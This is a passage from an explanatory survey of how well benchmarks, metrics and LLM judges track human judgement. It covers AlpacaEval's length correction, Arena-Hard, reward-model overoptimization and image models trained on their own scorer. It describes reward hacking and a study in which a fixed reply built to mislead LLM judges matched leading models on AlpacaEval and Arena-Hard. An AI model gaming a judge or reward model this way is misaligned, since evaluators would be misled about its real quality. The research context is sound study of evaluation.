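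One advantage of the narrow design is that the four models probably received similar amounts of benchmark-specific work, since Meta trained them all on the same amount of text and fine-tuned them with the same methods. The study therefore comes close to the case in which all models gain equally from such work. Under these conditions, scores on the usual academic tests mostly rose and fell with human preference. The study cannot show whether this would hold across models from competing developers.

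### Chat benchmarks and the correction for length

Designers of chat benchmarks took a more direct approach, giving models open-ended requests, having a strong language model judge the answers, and comparing the resulting ranking with Arena's. MT-Bench was an early example. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) used votes from 58 experts and thousands of Arena visitors, and found that strong judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. This is agreement on individual items, and it depends on how different the answers are. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, agreement fell toward 70% for models close in quality, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

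AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge. It gives the probability that the model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. AlpacaEval did not originally correct for length, because people in its data favoured long answers too. Once it became a public leaderboard, developers could exploit the judge's preference for long answers much further than they could have with human readers.

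Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how large the effect was by changing only the instructions to the models. When they told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, its win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9%, and when they asked for as much detail as possible, it was 64.3%. Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. It starts from a regression that predicts each of the judge's decisions:

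P(model wins) = logistic(θ + φ · tanh(ΔL / SD(ΔL)) + ψ · γ)

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. θ is the model's strength relative to the baseline, and ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers. φ measures how much extra length helps this model with the judge, and the tanh function reduces the effect of each further increase in length. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. After fitting the formula, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate.

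For example, a model with a θ of −0.5 and a φ of 0.8 has a 38% chance of winning if the length and instruction terms are both left out. If its answer is one SD longer than the baseline's, including the length term adds 0.8 × 0.76, or 0.61, and raises the chance to 53%. A developer might try to abuse the correction by truncating the model's worst answers, so that the formula would attribute the losses to their shortness. To prevent this, Dubois and colleagues slightly penalise large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute a poor result to the model first.

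With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the three levels of detail. Claude 2.1's win rate still rose from 25.3% to 30.3% when it was asked for detail, either because some bias remains or because its detailed answers were more useful. The correction doesn't separate these two effects, so it may also remove part of the advantage a longer answer has when it contains more helpful information.

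Even so, the corrected ranking matched human votes better. On 38 models, Spearman's correlation with Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. That means the typical gap between a model's AlpacaEval and Arena ranks fell from nearly four places to just over two. A bootstrap test, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data, gave a p-value of 0.07, so the improvement is not certain. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, climbed 20 places. The biggest drops were among open models that developers had trained with human feedback. Dubois and colleagues note that this would be expected if those developers had exploited the benchmark's bias towards long answers. Optimisation had therefore probably already affected AlpacaEval's 0.94, and some of the rise to 0.98 may have come from undoing that damage.

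### How Arena-Hard works

In April 2024, the team behind Arena published Arena-Hard, a benchmark made from Arena's own traffic. Its designers also wanted a way to produce fresh test sets whenever an old one wore out, without paying experts to write them. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* introduced the method, and Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, described it in more detail:

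1. Start with 200,000 prompts that visitors typed into Arena, and remove duplicates, longer conversations and prompts that are not in English.
2. Group prompts with similar meanings, which gives about 4,000 topics.
3. Have GPT-4 Turbo count how many of seven qualities each prompt has: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application.
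4. Discard prompts with fewer than six of these qualities and topics that average fewer than five. Choose 250 of the remaining topics at random and take two prompts from each.
5. For each of the 500 prompts, have GPT-4 Turbo work out its own answer and then compare the tested model's answer with one from an older GPT-4 on a five-point scale. Repeat with the two answers in reverse order, because judges can favour whichever comes first.
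6. Fit a Bradley-Terry model to the 1,000 verdicts and convert the result into a win rate against the older GPT-4.

The filter removes greetings and requests for flirty text messages and keeps mostly technical problems, such as game programming and mathematical proofs. A full run cost about $25. WildBench, another benchmark from 2024, also uses difficult requests from real users and an LLM judge, while MixEval draws on a mix of existing benchmarks.

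LMSYS evaluated Arena-Hard with two new measures, separability and agreement. Separability is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, with the intervals computed by resampling the verdicts 100 times. Agreement is the average score over the pairs that Arena itself separates. A pair scores +1 if Arena-Hard also separates it and puts it in the same order as Arena, −1 if Arena-Hard separates it in the opposite order, and 0 if Arena-Hard cannot separate it. This measure therefore differs from the pairwise agreement defined earlier. Li and colleagues describe an average over all pairs, but their result of 90.9% would then be impossible, because Arena separated only 85.8% of the pairs.

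LMSYS compared three benchmarks on 20 of the top models on Arena at the time:

| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval with length control | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per model | 160 | 800 | 1,000 (500, each judged twice) |
| Separability | 22.6% | 83.2% | 87.4% |
| Agreement with Arena | 26.1% | 81.2% | 89.1% |
| Spearman's correlation with Arena | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

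### The objection to Spearman's correlation

The three benchmarks look almost equally good by Spearman's correlation, but LMSYS objects that this statistic ignores uncertainty. MT-Bench scored 0.91 even though the confidence intervals of most models overlapped. It could separate only 43 of the 190 pairs among twenty models, so it would usually not have helped a developer choose between two similar versions of a model.

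Kendall's correlation supports part of this complaint. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same 20 models and reported a τ of 0.64 for MT-Bench and 0.80 for Arena-Hard. These values correspond to 34 rank inversions for MT-Bench and 19 for Arena-Hard. Spearman's correlations of 0.90 and 0.93 barely show this large difference.

But the agreement score can also mislead, because a benchmark loses points both for being wrong and for being unsure. MT-Bench's 26.1% comes to about 43 points over the roughly 163 pairs of models that Arena separated. Since MT-Bench separated only 43 pairs, it must have put practically all of them in Arena's order. The pairs it ordered differently from Arena were ones it could not confidently separate, and more questions might have resolved many of them. A benchmark can therefore have a low agreement score because it is noisy, even if its confidence intervals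 show that noise when read alongside the scores.

The Brier score in the table does distinguish these cases. For each pair of models, the benchmark's intervals give a probability that the first is better, and the score is the average squared distance between this probability and Arena's result. A correct prediction made with 90% confidence scores 0.01, a correct one made with 60% confidence scores 0.16, and a wrong one made with 90% confidence scores 0.81. MT-Bench did slightly better than AlpacaEval, which more often gave high confidence to wrong predictions. LMSYS calculated a score of 0.08 for a random sample of 20,000 human votes. Arena-Hard, for $25, predicted the full Arena ranking about as well as those votes did.

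High separability alone means little, because adding prompts increases it even if the judge is biased. When LMSYS used Claude 3 Opus as the judge instead of GPT-4 Turbo, separability fell only from 87.4% to 83.7%, but agreement fell to 66.7%. Together, these figures imply that the Claude judge confidently placed at least ten pairs in the wrong order, by Arena's standard. It penalised small errors in code and mathematics less than GPT-4 Turbo did, and it raised the scores of the Claude 3 models by 11 to 17 points. It raised the scores of two small open models even more, by 22 and 23.5 points, so bias toward its own family was only part of the problem.

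### Testing a benchmark on the ranking that shaped it

Arena-Hard's designers took their prompts from Arena and then measured success by agreement with Arena. If designers try several versions of a benchmark and keep the one that matches best, the published agreement will partly reflect luck with the particular models tested. Suppose ten versions all have a true correlation of 0.90 with a human ranking, and a designer measures each on 20 models. If the measurement errors were independent, the highest of the ten measured correlations would be about 0.95 on average. Versions tested on the same 20 models share much of their error, so the effect is probably smaller, but it always inflates the published agreement.

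How much room there was for such choices can be seen from the results with other judges. Li and colleagues scored the same 500 prompts with four different models:

| Judge | Agreement with Arena | Spearman's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.9% | 0.93 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.8% | 0.95 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.7% | 0.77 |
| Llama 3 70B | 65.6% | 0.71 |

The headline figure of 90.9% comes from the judge with the highest agreement of the four. The choice of prompts mattered about as much. Two sets of 500 unfiltered prompts drawn at random from Arena reached 57.5% and 66.1% agreement, against 84.2% for Arena-Hard under the same simplified scoring, even though random prompts are much closer to what Arena's visitors ask than Arena-Hard's technical problems are. The random sets separated nearly as many pairs of models as Arena-Hard, 75% to 76% against 80.5%, but often put them in a different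 order from the human ranking. GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts reproduced that ranking well on hard technical prompts and much less well on ordinary ones. The 90.9% therefore describes a particular combination of prompts and judge, not LLM judges in general.

Li and colleagues provide some evidence against the charge of circularity. They applied the same filter to WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations unrelated to Arena, and the resulting benchmark had 88.6% agreement with Arena, compared with 36.4% for random WildChat prompts. Using Llama 3 instead of GPT-4 Turbo to choose the prompts also made little difference. The method therefore doesn't depend on happening to pick good Arena prompts. However, these tests compared the same 20 models or a subset of them.

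The judge and the voters may also share a taste for long, neatly formatted answers, which could make them agree even if those answers were no better. To test this, Li and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model to estimate the effects of length, headings, bold type and lists, and removed them from both Arena's ranking and the judge's. Agreement between the two rankings rose from 94.4% to 98.6%, so a shared taste for these features does not explain it, although the test did not cover features that are harder to count, such as a confident tone. The human ranking in this test came only from votes on difficult English prompts. Agreement with Arena as a whole is 90.9%.

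A cleaner test would fix the prompts and the judge first, then compare the rankings on models that were not used in the design. *EvalBuilder* (2026), which examines whether language models can build cheaper versions of existing benchmarks, reports agreement separately for pairs of models that the builder could see and pairs with at least one held-out model. It measures agreement with the original benchmark, but designers could apply the same procedure to human rankings.

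### Agreement depends on which models are included

Length-controlled AlpacaEval had a correlation with Arena of 0.98 in the paper that introduced it and 0.92 in a paper by Li and colleagues, who used 20 leading models instead of 38 and only Arena's English votes. With 20 models, even a correlation of 0.94 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.85 to 0.98, so the differences in Spearman's correlation between the three benchmarks in LMSYS's table are too small to rank them.

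Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, studied this problem with data on more than 40 benchmarks and over 200 models, up to January 2024. Developers usually validate a new benchmark by correlating its scores with those of an established one, often on a handful of models. The paper calls this benchmark agreement testing. Kendall's correlation (τ) between MT-Bench and Arena ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on which models they compared. Li and colleagues' τ of 0.64 for MT-Bench, on leading models, is at the bottom of that range, while Perlitz and colleagues found 0.87 on 20 models drawn at random. With the smallest sets of models, the correlation between a typical pair of benchmarks had a standard deviation of nearly 0.25.

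The similarity of the models mattered as well as their number. Models ranked next to each other, such as the third to seventh, produced lower correlations than random sets of the same size. Among the top three models, benchmarks almost never agreed on the order. This is the range restriction described earlier, and it also appeared within Arena-Hard. On the longer leaderboard that Li and colleagues published later in 2024, the five best models scored between 77.6% and 79.3%, with margins of error of about two points either way. Arena-Hard could not separate any of the ten pairs among them, although it had separated 87.4% of pairs among the original 20 models.

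The choice of reference benchmark changed the result too. Perlitz and colleagues measured Kendall's correlation with Arena for several benchmarks, each on 20 random models:

| Benchmark | Kendall's correlation with Arena |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.87 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 0.76 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 0.72 |
| AGIEval (human examination questions) | 0.66 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard (several academic tests combined) | 0.36 |

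MMLU ordered about one pair of models in eight differently from Arena's voters, so agreement with MMLU alone would have been imperfect evidence that a new benchmark matched their judgement. The low value for the Open LLM Leaderboard is striking because MMLU is one of its components, and the two correlated at 0.81. That leaderboard listed only openly released models, so its 20 models came from a different pool, and the low value may reflect those models as much as the tests.

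Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten models, chosen at random from the whole range of quality, and also reporting agreement for neighbouring models. They also advise combining several reference benchmarks into one by averaging each model's win rate. Together with their method for interpreting the result, this cut the standard deviation of the correlations from 0.31 to 0.10. They count a new benchmark as agreeing with the reference if its correlation is no more than one standard deviation below the average for other benchmarks. They reject fixed thresholds such as 0.8 because Pearson's correlation tends to be higher than Kendall's on the same data. By their fitted line, a Kendall value of 0.7 corresponds to a Pearson value of 0.81.

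This rule makes results more comparable, but it is lenient. If the correlations are roughly normally distributed, about 84% of benchmarks will pass, however well or badly they all match the reference. It also doesn't directly measure agreement with people unless the reference consists of human judgements. Benchmarks that share a flaw will agree with each other. Perlitz and colleagues note that two benchmarks may also correlate highly just because strong models are good at many things, even if the benchmarks test different abilities.

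Researchers still commonly validate benchmarks against other benchmarks. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) compared the ratings from its new protocol with three mathematics competitions and found Spearman correlations of 0.82 to 0.85. These estimates are imprecise, and the confidence interval for one competition runs from 0.74 to 0.95. *Benchmark^2* (2026) found a Kendall correlation of 0.99 between two collections of olympiad-style mathematics problems, OlympiadBench and OmniMath. This gives developers a good reason to run only one of them, but it would take new human judgements to show whether people would rank the same models in that order.

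## Experiments that optimise a score directly

The systems in a validation study usually come from different developers, and outsiders rarely know how much of each score came from work on that benchmark. A researcher can remove this uncertainty with an experiment that trains one model, or selects its outputs, to raise a chosen score and has someone else judge the outputs before and after. If the judges see no improvement, the extra points are score inflation. Such experiments on translation, summarisation, chat and image generation have produced both much better and much worse outputs.

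### Reinforcement learning on BLEU and ROUGE

A translation or summarisation model usually learns by predicting the next word of human-written text. This does not directly maximise BLEU or ROUGE (a family of word-overlap metrics for summaries), so researchers in the 2010s added a reinforcement learning stage. The model writes a complete output, a program scores it against the reference, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

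*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes using reinforcement learning to raise the BLEU score of a new neural translation system. The score of a combination of eight English–French models rose from 40.35 to 41.16. Bilingual raters then scored translations of 500 sentences from 0 to 6, and the average moved from 4.46 to 4.44. The same raters gave 3.87 to an older system with a BLEU score of 37.0. Between the older system and the neural one before reinforcement learning, each extra BLEU point came with 0.18 points of human rating. At that rate, reinforcement learning should have added 0.14 to the rating. The neural system beat the older one on both BLEU and human ratings, but the BLEU points added by reinforcement learning brought no improvement that raters could detect.

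Google offered three possible reasons: the sample was small, the gain in BLEU may have been too slight for people to notice, and BLEU may not match what raters care about. The experiment cannot distinguish between these, but Google left reinforcement learning out of its later tests on production data because of the doubt. Even the gain in BLEU was unreliable. On English–German, the training added about 0.4 points on the development set, the data used for tuning, but the average on the test set fell from 24.67 to 24.60.

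Summarisation gave a clearer result. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus and colleagues (2017) trained a news summarisation model in three ways: next-word prediction, reinforcement learning on ROUGE-L, and a weighted mix of the two. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the summary and a reference summary share in the same order, while ROUGE-1 counts shared words and ROUGE-2 counts shared word pairs. For 100 articles, five crowdworkers rated each summary from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written it.

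| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L (target) | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Reinforcement learning alone produced the highest ROUGE-L score and by far the least readable summaries, which often ended in short, broken sentences. One summary, about the racing driver Jenson Button, scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1 even though it ended with fragments such as "To lead 2,000 laps" and a stray "And". The ordinary model's summary of the same article scored 41.6. ROUGE-L ranked two of the three pairs of models in the opposite order to the human raters. Checking ROUGE-2, another overlap metric, would not have exposed the problem, because it also placed the reinforcement-learning model well above the ordinary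 one.

The mixed training lost about 60% of the gain in ROUGE-L but produced the summaries that people liked best. ROUGE measures word overlap, which depends little on grammar, so a model trained on ROUGE alone is not penalised for writing fragments. Next-word prediction does penalise fragments, because journalists seldom write them. Optimising ROUGE was therefore useful as long as another part of the training preserved the qualities that ROUGE doesn't measure.

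Optimising a different metric can improve one quality of a summary while making another worse. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) describes rewards based on whether a program can answer questions about an article from its summary. Human raters found the resulting summaries significantly more relevant, but one version, which weighted the separate scores in its reward equally, was significantly less readable. Question answering tests something closer to relevance than to readability.

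### When optimisation improved human ratings

Another remedy is to learn the target from human choices. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did this at OpenAI with posts from the website Reddit. Hired labellers compared pairs of summaries, and the researchers trained a reward model on their choices. Reinforcement learning then trained a summariser to maximise

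R = r − β · log(π_RL / π_start)

Here r is the reward model's score for a summary, and the two π terms are the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model assign to that summary. The second part is the KL penalty, and β sets its strength. The published dataset contains 64,832 comparisons.

Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the human-written references 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the references, the figure was 43%. The models trained with human feedback wrote longer summaries, which explained part of their advantage. After a correction for length, labellers still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter version to the references about 65% of the time, roughly 5 points less than before.

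The labellers who judged the final summaries belonged to the group whose preferences the reward model had learned, so the model could have picked up their quirks along with their good judgement. To reduce this risk, Stiennon and colleagues trained the labellers closely and compared their choices with the researchers'. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so the labellers' standards were at least not peculiar to them.

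The study also compared the reward model with ROUGE as a target for selection. The researchers generated several summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest score. Human approval peaked sooner and at a lower level when they selected by ROUGE than when they selected by the reward model. Only the scorer differed, so this is good evidence that the choice of target mattered.

ROUGE also agreed with labellers less often as the models improved. Agreement was about 57% on pairs of summaries from models trained only by imitation, but about 50%, no better than chance, on pairs from models trained with human feedback. Nobody had trained those models on ROUGE, so gaming cannot explain the fall. Either the new summaries differed in ways that word overlap does not measure, which would be benchmark drift, or the summaries in each pair had become closer in quality.

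When a translation model is optimised for a new metric, judging it only by the old one can mean rejecting a model that people find better in at least one respect. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) optimised models for BLEURT, a trained metric. BLEURT scores rose for all four language pairs, while scores on the older metric, BLEU, fell for three of them, including a drop from 28.8 to 20.8 for Japanese–English. Crowdworkers who compared the translations blind found that the new models left out less of the original meaning, though the improvement in overall adequacy was uneven. The human test had only 50 comparison tasks per pair of models, too few to measure small differences.

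The second experiment, from *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2020), compared two versions of an English–German system. Both were tuned on BLEU, one with the standard references and the other with references that people had paraphrased. On a later test set with standard references, the version tuned on paraphrases scored 39.8 BLEU against 45.0 for the other, but human raters gave it higher ratings on 1,000 sentences from that set. The loss of 5.2 points came mostly or entirely from features that raise BLEU but that people do not value, such as closeness to the usual wording of the references.

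In all these successes, the target contained more information about the qualities people wanted, either because researchers had fitted it to human choices or because they had improved the text it compared outputs with. In the two summarisation studies with the clearest gains, mixed training (Paulus and colleagues) and a KL penalty (Stiennon and colleagues) also limited how far the model could move. These results do not show that a better target would remain reliable under unlimited optimisation.

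### How far a reward model can be pushed

Measuring how quality changes under increasing pressure takes many human judgements at every step. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided this cost by letting one model play the part of the people:

1. They chose a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard, whose scores would count as true quality.
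2. A language model wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of requests, and the gold model marked the better answer in each pair. This produced 100,000 comparisons.
3. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these comparisons, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised the language model's answers against a proxy and recorded what the gold model thought of the results.

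They applied the pressure either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. To describe how far either method had moved the answers from their starting point, the researchers used a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-n selection, an exact formula gives the divergence:

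KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The gold score R, which starts at zero, followed a simple curve for each method:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

In both formulas, α describes the early benefit of optimisation and β how quickly that benefit runs out. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β), and the gold score returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The second curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a height of β times that distance, and returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The second formula probably fails very close to the start, because its slope grows without limit as d approaches zero.

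For a sense of scale, suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25 in best-of-n selection.

| Answers per request (n) | KL divergence | Distance d | Gold score R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Sixteen answers already give 90% of the possible benefit in this example, and the curve is flat near its peak, so a developer who went slightly past the peak would lose little benefit. But the proxy score would keep rising all the way to 60,000 answers, so a developer who relied on it could go much too far without noticing. In the real experiments, the proxy scores also kept rising after the gold scores had begun to fall.

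The researchers chose the formula for the best-of-n selection curve from data on up to 1,000 answers per request. When they then ran the experiment with up to 60,000, their earlier fit predicted the new gold scores well.

Larger proxy reward models allowed more optimisation before quality fell. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for reward models of all sizes, while β declined steadily as the models grew. If α is 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak in quality from a distance of 2.7 to 4.5 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79. More training data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not help.

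The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters had less to gain from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because its answers were better from the start, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also about the same for both. The experiment covered only two sizes, so the result may not extend to much larger models.

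The KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so its effect on quality was the same as stopping training earlier. The researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings. The result adds a practical doubt about the penalty to the theoretical one from heavy-tailed rewards described earlier. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection to reach the same proxy score, so a given divergence does not represent the same amount of optimisation for both methods.

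Normally distributed errors that are independent of quality cannot explain the fall after the peak, for the reasons given earlier. The researchers think the main cause is extremal Goodhart, in which answers move into a range where the proxy was trained on few examples.

Fresh comparisons should therefore help. If a developer divides the same distance into k rounds and trains a new reward model before each, the formula adds βd · ln k to the final gold score. With α at 1, β at 0.5 and a distance of 2.7, four rounds would raise the score from 1.36 to 3.23. This is a calculation, not an experimental result. It assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the curve holds over short distances. The researchers expect it to fail if the rounds become too short.

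The main weakness of the study is that no person judged the answers. The gold model came from the same family as the proxies and may have shared some of their errors, which would hide part of the damage from optimisation. In one example from the paper, the language model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, and the proxy selected the best of its answers. From ten answers the proxy selected "A sponge", from 100 a tornado, and from 30,000 a pothole. The gold model scored the sponge at 0.48 and the pothole at 0.55, so it rated the most heavily optimised answer slightly above the correct one.

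Some human evidence shows the same pattern. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised their reward model much harder than in their main experiment, labellers liked the summaries better at first and then less. Eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' choices. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) later found a similar rise and fall in methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model, though GPT-4 judged the outputs. The evidence that quality peaks and then falls is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formulas, which describe how one reward model scores outputs optimised against another.

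### What LLM judges reward

Developers can optimise for an LLM judge in much the same way as for a reward model. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested a program that gave the same fixed reply to every request. Its win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard matched or beat those of leading models, which shows that a system can score very highly without giving any useful answers. The researchers designed the reply to mislead the judge, so the result does not show how inflated ordinary scores are.

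A subtler risk is that a judge may consistently overrate a quality that is easy to train. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues examined this with Arena-Hard in *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024). They changed the judge's instructions so that it rated each answer on five criteria as well as overall. Across the tested models, the correlation between style and overall score, averaged over four judges, was 0.999, compared with 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

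These correlations do not prove that style determined the verdict. The same judge supplied both numbers, and it may have settled on a winner first and then marked that answer up on style. Good models may also write well and get their facts right. The researchers therefore ran a second test, in which they edited the answers of the top-scoring model and had a judge score them again:

| Change to the answers | Fall in the score |
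|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false in each answer | 13% |
| Text compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

This is causal evidence, because the rest of each answer stayed as close as possible to the original. A false fact lowered the model's score far less than an unpleasant tone did. The comparison is not quite fair, since the false fact changed one detail while the sarcasm affected the whole answer. People might also have marked sarcastic answers down severely, but the test did not measure this. Still, a developer who only wanted a higher score would learn from these results to work on tone and fullness before accuracy.

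Feuer and colleagues suggest that developers had already moved in this direction, perhaps unintentionally. In their tests, a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with only 8 billion parameters ranked above GPT-4, and they describe its answers as long, polite and didactic. Among eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores had a correlation of 0.81 with Arena's human ranking, but 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with known answers. The last two figures are imprecise because there were so few models, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.51 correlation runs from about −0.3 to 0.9.

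Arena's correlation was 0.65 with LiveBench and 0.68 with HELM, so human votes also differed from the answer keys. An LLM judge that favours style may reflect a human preference and exaggerate it, as AlpacaEval's judge did with length. Optimising for such a judge could raise human votes for a while without making the answers more accurate.

### Image models trained on a benchmark's own scorer

GenEval measures how well image generators follow prompts that specify objects, numbers, colours and positions, such as one object to the left of another. An object detector checks the pictures. Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method from 2025, used GenEval's scorer as the reward for training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and raised the model's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95.

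Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, tested the trained model on 398 new prompts. Of these, 258 asked for harder combinations of familiar objects, and 140 involved everyday objects that the GenEval scorer does not recognise. Two automatic judges checked each image, one a different object detector and the other a vision-language model, which answers questions about an image. Both judges accepted 41.2% of the original model's images and 68.0% of the trained model's. The gain was about as large for the unrecognised objects (from 67.1% to 92.8%) as for the familiar ones (from 27.2% to 54.6%), so the GenEval scorer's list of objects cannot explain everything the model learned.

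Human labellers confirmed the improvement in a harder comparison. For each prompt, the original model generated 16 images and another vision-language model picked the best. The labellers compared this pick with a single image from the trained model, without knowing which model had made each image.

| Judge | Best of 16 from the original model | One image from the trained model | Lead of the trained model |
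|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | 5.5 points |
| Object detector | 59.5% | 70.4% | 10.8 points |
| Vision-language model | 77.1% | 76.6% | −0.5 points |

Human raters gave the trained model a lead over the best of sixteen attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 10.3 points. A second human check on newly drawn sets of images found a lead of 6.5 points. The model has clearly improved, but one automatic judge overestimated its lead and the other underestimated it.

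The detector recognised 89.7% of the trained model's correct images but only 78.9% of the correct picks from the original model. If its error rates on the picks had matched those on the trained model's images, the measured lead would have been 4.4 points instead of 10.8. GenEval's official scorer was even more uneven. On prompts with familiar objects, the official scorer and the version used as the reward passed 81% to 86% of the trained model's correct images but only 56% to 70% of the correct picks. They gave the trained model leads of 10 to 17 points, compared with 6 to 7 from human judges. The trained model's advantage on GenEval was therefore partly real improvement and partly score inflation.

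The vision-language judge failed for another reason. It accepted 34.7% of the wrong images among the picks but only 18.8% of the trained model's wrong images. The picks had already passed a similar model's check, so their remaining errors tended to be ones that such models miss. So even a judge that is independent of the training reward can share the weaknesses of the program that selected the outputs.

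The gain in human judgement was largest on the 79 prompts that specified a position. For 51.9% of these, a person could find a correct image among eight from the original model, while a single image from the trained model was correct for 92.4%. On the other 319 prompts, about three images from the original model were enough to match one from the trained model. Training had a large effect where the scorer checked a definite requirement that the original model often failed. Elsewhere, it mostly made the model succeed more often at what it could already do.

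The training also made images of the same prompt less varied, which GenEval does not measure. By Bhatnagar's estimate, 32 images of one prompt contained the equivalent of 4.3 clearly different pictures before training and 3.1 after. The human labellers checked whether an image matched its prompt, not whether it was attractive, but the picks and the trained model's images scored similarly on two automatic measures of appeal. All the prompts followed GenEval's sentence patterns, so the gain on freely worded requests may be smaller.

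Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, used a less direct kind of pressure. They trained three image generators on prompts from GenEval2, a newer benchmark, and tested them on prompts held back from training. A vision-language model acted as critic and described the mistakes in each image. It came from the same family as the benchmark's scorer but was a different, larger model. The table compares the benchmark's score with that of a judge from another family and with the older GenEval:

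| Image generator | GenEval2 score | Judge from another family | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 33.9 → 45.3 | 50.4 → 59.2 | 73.9 → 77.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 19.6 → 30.7 | 35.4 → 47.9 | 67.3 → 74.1 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 23.5 → 25.4 | 40.9 → 43.9 | 76.4 → 77.5 |

All three measures rose for all three generators, so the gain was not specific to one family of judges. These are still automatic judgements, and a further experiment shows what they can miss. The researchers told the critic to include warm sunset light in every suggested revision, although no user had asked for it. After training with two simpler methods, between 82% and nearly 100% of the images had sunset light, up from under 3%.

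GenEval2's score does not penalise unrequested lighting. One of these methods raised Qwen-Image-2512's score from 31.8 to 37.6 on the full set of prompts, even though most of its pictures now had an unwanted sunset. Li and colleagues instead had the critic write two versions of each revision that differed only in the mistake to correct, and trained on the difference between them. This kept sunsets at about their original rate and raised the score to 49.3. The method worked because the researchers had planted the habit themselves and knew to count sunsets. They could not have used the score to detect a habit they hadn't thought to look for.

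## Machine translation, where people re-check the metrics every year

Training one model on one score shows what optimisation can do, but finding out how it has affected a whole field's scores takes repeated human judgements of new systems, such as those WMT collects. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the twentieth edition of WMT. The languages, the texts and the way people give their judgements have changed many times since the first edition, so the record is better for seeing how well metrics worked on each generation of systems than for measuring a steady trend.

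### How BLEU works

BLEU, the oldest metric still in wide use, compares an output with a reference by counting matching sequences of one, two, three and four words. For each length, it divides the number of matches by the number of sequences in the output. This gives four precisions, p₁ to p₄. A repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in the reference, so an output cannot gain by repeating "the". The score is

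BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

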